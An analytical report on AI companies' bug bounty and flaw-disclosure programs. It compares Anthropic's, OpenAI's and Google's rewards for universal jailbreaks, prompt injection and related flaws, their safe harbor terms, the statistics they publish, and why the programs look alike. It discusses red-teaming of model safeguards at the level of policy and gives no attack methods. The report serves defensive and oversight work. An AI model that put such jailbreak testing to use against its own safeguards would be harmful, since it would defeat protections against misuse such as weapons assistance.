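A second paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), called for a better system for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. According to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, the paper built on a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton, where academics, officials and companies discussed the future of AI evaluation. HackerOne took part and argued that methods for managing software vulnerabilities could be adapted to AI.

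The 2025 paper also influenced the design of FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting flaws that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026. Following the paper, they accept reports of any flaw, whether or not it has caused harm or involves an attacker. Most existing channels accept fewer kinds of flaws, and each has its own form. For example, a person reporting a flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's Bugcrowd program and CERT (a center that coordinates responses to software flaws) has to complete at least 30 required fields (5, 8, 4 and 13, respectively).

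FLARE-AI has six required fields. Reporters state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and they see further questions only where those apply. They can download the finished report without storing it on a server, or have it sent to the companies, government agencies and public databases they select. The tool suggests recipients based on the affected system, but the reporter decides. The report is in a standard format that the recipients' software can read.

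The researchers consulted 49 experts, including two each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one from Google, and asked security researchers to try early versions of the tool with real flaws they had found. They do not yet have evidence that the tool increases reporting or speeds up fixes. It also can't help someone whose non-disclosure agreement forbids sending a report elsewhere. Jailbreaks from the private bounties could be shared through the tool only if the companies changed their terms or forwarded the reports themselves.

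### Which proposals companies have adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper. Longpre and colleagues still thought the scope was somewhat ambiguous. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

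On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research. It covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorized, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorized work. They are not allowed to decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith or to withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations the standard aligns with.

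Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research, while its older one for traditional security research is on by default in new programs. HackerOne offers the AI framework to its own customers, which include Anthropic. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd and Google runs its own program, so they would have to write similar promises into their own rules. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported at the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside research. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment.

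The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's security bounty still let Anthropic decide, in its "sole determination", whether a tester acted in good faith. HackerOne's standard rules this out. Anthropic invites people to email it jailbreaks, but its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, so it is unclear whether the safe harbor protects people who do so. Testers in the biology bounty are in a safer position because Anthropic gives them a model specifically to attack.

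Google has the most permissive disclosure policy but offers the least explicit legal protection. Its general bounty rules and the Google abuse rules that covered AI until October 2025 required testers to obey the law but did not promise that Google would not sue them. Its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI does include an exception for educational and scientific work. Google recommends testing from a separate account because it may disable the account and cannot guarantee that it will restore it.

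| Program | What testers may publish | Promise not to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | That it exists and that they take part | None in the public terms |
| Anthropic's security bounty | Flaws, after Anthropic confirms the timing | Yes, if Anthropic decides they acted in good faith; jailbreaks are out of scope |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Depends on an unpublished agreement | None in the announcement |
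| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | No rule in the announcement | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI's security bounty (July 2024 rules) | Flaws, after OpenAI authorizes release | Yes, including for research on model behavior |
| Google's AI bounty | Flaws, after reasonable notice | None in Google's general rules of early 2025 |

Companies have made less visible progress on sharing reports with each other. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the Frontier Model Forum planned to extend its information sharing beyond its members. This could give smaller developers earlier warning of a jailbreak, but Anthropic did not say whether the shared information would include findings from its biology bounty.

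### What companies publish about their bounties

| Program | People | Hours | Findings | Payments | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 private round | 183 active testers | About 4,720 | 113 reports, none universal | $95,000 | No count |
| Anthropic's 2025 public challenge | 13,960, of whom 339 passed a question | About 3,700 for the 339 | Four winning entries, one universal | $55,000 | No count |
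| Anthropic's later private tests | Not published | About 1,736 for the production system | 21 high-risk vulnerabilities across four systems | Not published | No count, but a description of redesigned classifiers |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Not published | Not published | Six rewarded by mid-2026 | Recent average only | Not published |
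| Google's AI bounty to December 2024 | Not published | Not published | More than 140 reports | More than $50,000 | About one report in six |
| Google's 2025 AI event in Tokyo | Not published | Not published | More than 70 reports | More than $400,000 | Not published |

Anthropic's figures are the most useful for judging how hard a safeguard is to break, because they include the time testers spent. But they come from individual tests, and Anthropic publishes no running total for its standing biology program. It also published much less about payments and participation after early 2025.

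Google does not publish testers' hours, but its figures show that one in six of 140 reports led to a change. That is about 23 fixes, at roughly $2,100 in rewards per fix. Google paid more than 700 researchers across all its bounties in 2025, but its annual review does not give the number who worked on AI.

Most of the available numbers on OpenAI's public programs come from Bugcrowd's automatic counters. A few days after OpenAI announced the Safety Bug Bounty, DIGIT found that the program had rewarded two vulnerabilities, with an average payout of $500. By the time the total reached six, the average for the previous three months had fallen to the $250 minimum. Every reward in those months must therefore have been $250, and at least one larger reward must have been paid earlier. Because the average covers only three months, multiplying it by six would not give the total paid.

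None of the figures in the table would help someone reproduce a jailbreak, so confidentiality is not a good reason to withhold them. A company might still prefer to publish only the tests that make its safeguards look strong. It could avoid being suspected of this by promising, before each round, to report the number of active testers, their estimated hours, the valid findings, the total paid and the number of fixes, whatever the result.

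## Whether OpenAI and Google followed Anthropic

OpenAI probably borrowed part of the design of its biology bounty from Anthropic, but it introduced the bounty with a model at a capability threshold, which explains the timing better than imitation does. Google did not follow Anthropic, because it was already paying for reports of AI flaws in 2023 and still does not pay for jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised their rewards for universal jailbreaks, but there is little direct evidence that they were competing for testers.

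### The programs in December 2026

The table gives the latest known terms of the three companies' programs for AI flaws. It leaves out their conventional security bounties.

| Program | Target | Top reward | Who may take part | What testers may publish | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks, tested on biology questions | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Only that the program exists and that they take part | First round August 2024; standing program by May 2026 |
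| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with hacking | None | Anyone | Findings, after agreeing on the timing | June 2026 |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks, tested on biology questions | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | No prompts, replies or findings (July 2025 terms) | First round July 2025; standing program July 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, ban evasion | $7,500 | Anyone | No rule in the announcement | March 2026 |
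| Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that harm users or Google, such as prompt injection and model theft | $30,000 with multipliers | Anyone, except under sanctions | Findings, after reasonable notice | October 2025; AI rules since October 2023 |

### The case for imitation

OpenAI announced its biology bounty in July 2025, eleven months after Anthropic's first announcement and five months after Anthropic's public challenge. Anthropic's rules were already public by then, so the dates are consistent with OpenAI copying Anthropic. If it did, the two bounties should also share details that OpenAI had no particular reason to choose.

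A company that changed its rules for AI flaws after Anthropic did was not necessarily following Anthropic, because many companies were changing theirs at the time. Piao and colleagues counted seven that did so in 2023, at least twenty in 2024 and more than fifteen in 2025 by August. But few companies accepted jailbreaks, so the general trend does not explain why OpenAI began paying for them.

The broad similarities are also weak evidence that OpenAI and Google followed Anthropic. Like Anthropic, both companies look for universal jailbreaks with a fixed set of questions, choose testers from applications and make them sign non-disclosure agreements. But private bounties usually require non-disclosure, and any company that tests safeguards against biological weapons has good reason to check who the testers are. The idea of paying people to find safety flaws had been public since Brundage and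 colleagues proposed it in 2020.

The details are more revealing. OpenAI described a "ten-level bio/chem challenge" with two main prizes, and most of its features had already appeared in one of Anthropic's bounties:

- **Ten questions.** Anthropic used ten in its 2024 private round. As Sharma and colleagues explain, a jailbreak counted as universal only if the model answered all of them in detail.
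- **Levels and two prizes.** Anthropic's public challenge had eight levels. According to HackerOne, it offered $20,000 for passing them all with one jailbreak and $10,000 for doing so with several. OpenAI offered $25,000 and $10,000 for the same two achievements.
- **A $25,000 maximum.** Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) had offered the same amount two months earlier.

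OpenAI could have read about all these features before it designed its own bounty. A rough calculation shows why such matches seem significant. Suppose a company working alone would choose ten questions half the time, a $25,000 top prize a fifth of the time, and a separate $10,000 prize for using several prompts a tenth of the time. If those choices are independent, it would match all three by chance 1% of the time.

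However, the probabilities are guesses, and the matches come from three different Anthropic bounties, which makes some of them much easier to find. Ten and $25,000 are also round numbers that many organizers might choose, and $25,000 is the maximum in Amazon's Nova bounty too.

The $10,000 prize is the best evidence of copying, since such a prize is unusual in a contest about universal jailbreaks. But OpenAI could have thought of it independently, because a real attacker can use several prompts.

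OpenAI also differed from Anthropic in requiring one prompt from a clean chat, whereas Anthropic's 2024 testers could use any technique. Its GPT-5 round kept the ten levels, but the GPT-5.5 round had five questions and no fixed prize for using several prompts. If OpenAI started from Anthropic's design, it later departed from it. Anthropic had meanwhile moved toward paying on a sliding scale.

Neither OpenAI's July 2025 announcement nor its announcement of its standing program a year later mentions Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't follow Anthropic, because a company has little reason to credit a competitor. A statement from the people who designed the bounty would be much more informative.

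OpenAI could also have learned from Anthropic without deliberately copying it. In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies promised to share information with one another about attempts to get past their safeguards (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month as the commitments. Kahn reports that Gray Swan tests models before release for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ideas for running a jailbreak contest could have spread through any of these contacts.

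### The White House commitment and outside scorecards

The companies' bounties might be similar because all three made the same White House commitment on bounties in July 2023, not because one company copied another. If that commitment led to the jailbreak bounties, we would expect the companies to mention it, act at about the same time and pay for similar things.

*Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* (Crisp and Keller, 2023) described Google's AI rules as part of the company's effort to implement the commitments. Anthropic wrote more cautiously in August 2024 that its jailbreak program "aligns with" the commitments and with a code of conduct developed through the G7, a group of large democracies. OpenAI's July 2025 and July 2026 announcements of its biology bounty cite neither the commitments nor the code.

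The dates are too far apart to suggest a common response. Google published its AI rules about three months after the promise, Anthropic announced its jailbreak program after almost 13 months, and OpenAI first offered money for a universal jailbreak after nearly two years. The companies also used the promise to justify programs with different scopes, since Google's rules excluded the findings that Anthropic wanted.

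Public attention may have had some influence. On the first anniversary of the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* published an assessment based on replies from six of the seven original signatories. According to Wang and colleagues, it found less evidence of progress on outside reporting than on red teaming. Anthropic announced its jailbreak bounty less than a month later, but it had probably been planning the program for longer than that, and it already ran a smaller safety bounty.

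Wang and colleagues later graded 16 companies on the commitments, using information the companies had published by the end of 2024. For bounties, they asked two yes-or-no questions:

- Had the company established bounties, contests or prizes?
- Had it included AI systems in an existing bug bounty?

The average score on these questions was 34.4%, or 11 of 32 possible points. Eight companies scored zero, so the other eight shared the 11 points, and three of them must have earned both points. OpenAI was one of the three, since it missed only five of the paper's 30 indicators, none of which concerned bounties.

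OpenAI therefore had full marks for bounties more than six months before it first paid for universal jailbreaks. This scorecard could put pressure on a company with no bounty, but it gave OpenAI no reason to widen its own. It also scored programs that pay for jailbreaks the same as programs that exclude them.

The Future of Life Institute does make that distinction in its 2025 comparison of developers' bounties. The comparison dates from the same month as OpenAI's first biology bounty, so it probably came too late to prompt that bounty. The institute's 2026 index counted bounties that cover catastrophic risks as progress at Meta, so a developer can now gain some public credit for running one. That could encourage Google to pay for jailbreaks, but it has not visibly changed Google's rules.

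The government set up no system for monitoring the White House commitment, so its effects are hard to establish. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish reports after making such promises, partly to show whether the promises changed what they did. There is a direct statement linking Google's AI rules to the commitment, but no comparable evidence for OpenAI's biology bounty.

### The effect of capability thresholds

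If capability thresholds were the common cause, each company should introduce a biology bounty when one of its models needs stronger protection, and describe the bounty in those terms. The record fits this explanation much better.

Anthropic held its May 2025 round to prepare for ASL-3, and released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards four days after the round closed. Eight weeks after that release, OpenAI announced its first biology bounty, for ChatGPT agent, which was at OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI said the bounty was meant to strengthen its safeguards for "advanced AI capabilities in biology".

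OpenAI opened its bounty when it had a product that needed the protection, although it could have done so at any time after August 2024. This timing suggests that imitating Anthropic was not its only motive. Anthropic's 2024 private round came well before Opus 4, so Anthropic started earlier relative to its own threshold, but it was already testing the kind of safeguard it expected to need.

Thresholds also help explain what the bounties cover. Both companies worry about sustained help with a biological weapon, so each could have decided independently to test a fixed set of biology questions and require success on all of them.

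By July 2025, OpenAI could also patch its biology classifiers quickly, which removed much of its 2023 objection to paying for jailbreaks. But neither that nor its threshold required it to run a bounty, because it could have relied entirely on the private testing companies and government institutes it was already using. Anthropic had shown by February 2025 that a bounty could attract hundreds of capable people and find weaknesses at modest cost. Most plausibly, OpenAI needed outside tests because of its threshold and used Anthropic's experience when it chose how to run them.

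The size of the rewards does not help much to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's initial $25,000 prize matched Anthropic's, which is consistent with imitation, but two companies trying to attract the same kind of expert for similar work could easily offer similar amounts independently.

### Google's program grew out of its security bounty

Google's AI bounty program keeps the staff, exclusions and payment rules of the company's security bounty, as we would expect if it grew out of that bounty. Google has run its main reward program continuously since November 2010, more than a decade before it added AI rules.

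Google also drew on its own people and methods. Ryan Rinaldi, one of Crisp and Keller's co-authors, managed Google's bounty for abuse. They based the AI criteria on a report by Google's AI red team, which had identified the tactics real attackers would be most likely to use. Kotsovinos and Flynn announced the 2025 program alongside a tool for repairing insecure code and an updated security framework. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the program uses the same reward multipliers as Google's other bounties.

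Google excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty more than nine months before Anthropic announced that it would pay for them. It defended the exclusion in December 2024 and repeated it in October 2025. If Google had been following Anthropic, it would probably have relaxed this rule or at least run a separate private program. A search for a Google bounty covering jailbreaks or CBRN content in 2026 found none, though Google could have an unannounced one.

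The closest thing to a response came four months after Anthropic's announcement, when Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox attributed the interest to academics and bug hunters who wanted a wider scope, and did not mention Anthropic. Anthropic's program may have encouraged some of those requests, but researchers were already studying jailbreaks extensively.

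Google's explanation is more similar to OpenAI's than to anything Anthropic wrote. In 2023, OpenAI said that safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Google made nearly the same argument about the format two years later, according to SecurityWeek. Both companies were trying to fit jailbreaks into programs designed for software flaws and encountered the same problems, so the similarity doesn't show that Google copied OpenAI.

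OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty also clearly grew out of security work, since OpenAI triages its submissions jointly with those to the security bounty. The biology bounty is much more separate, and OpenAI recruited for it partly from an existing list of trusted biology red-teamers. It may therefore have grown mainly out of OpenAI's work with outside experts rather than its security bounty.

Reward sizes are weaker evidence of whether AI safety bounties grew out of security bounties. Piao and colleagues found 13 companies with separate price ranges for AI flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less, but none paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional one. OpenAI's top rewards follow the same order, with $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak and a base reward of up to $100,000 for an exceptional security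 flaw. But this doesn't show that the biology bounty came from the security bounty, because a severe software flaw can expose every customer's data and might deserve the higher reward anyway.

### Whether the companies compete for testers

Anthropic's maximum reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 by May 2026. OpenAI began at $25,000 in July 2025 and doubled its prize to $50,000 a year later. If the companies were competing for testers, an increase by one should lead the other to respond, especially if the same people could work for either program.

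Only part of the record fits this pattern. OpenAI matched Anthropic's $25,000 bounty within two months, but its GPT-5.5 round still offered $25,000 when Anthropic was offering $35,000. In July 2026, OpenAI offered much more than Anthropic. By early December, Anthropic had had almost five months to respond, but a news search found no increase.

There are reasons to expect competition for testers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, has seen fewer capable testers, and he told Kahn that the company's own community would be shrinking without its efforts to keep members involved. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites its best performers to test real systems. It has more reason to train newcomers if experienced testers are hard to find.

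But Fredrikson was talking mainly about attacks on agents, and he thought someone without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. The supply of biology testers may be quite different. The companies also haven't published how many people take part in both biology programs.

Better safeguards could also push up rewards without any competition, because they take longer to beat. In Anthropic's later tests, the reported time for a complete success rose from an average of 27 hours against one safeguard to 100 hours for the one person who beat its replacement. At a constant reward of $25,000, the pay for an hour of successful work would have fallen from about $930 to $250. To keep hourly pay the same, Anthropic would have had to offer roughly $93,000, although one person's hours are a poor basis for setting a price.

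OpenAI's doubled prize is harder to explain by difficulty alone. OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.5 as well as the newer GPT-5.6, even though testers had been attacking GPT-5.5 for more than two months for the original prize. This suggests OpenAI wanted more applicants or more effort from its testers. It might also have wanted the same reward for both models while their testing periods overlapped.

OpenAI increased its security bounty in a different context. The March 2025 increase came four months before OpenAI offered anything for a biology jailbreak, and SecurityWeek described it as part of a wider set of security initiatives. Hale (2026), in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, connected the November 2026 increases to growing concern about attacks that use AI. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI wanted to encourage independent researchers to look for flaws in its software.

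The loyalty bonuses OpenAI introduced in November are the best sign of competition, but OpenAI would have a reason to offer them even if Anthropic had no program. A company has more reason to reward returning researchers if they could easily work elsewhere, and skilled security researchers can choose among hundreds of companies' bounties. The bonuses also apply to security flaws, and OpenAI has announced nothing similar for biology testers.
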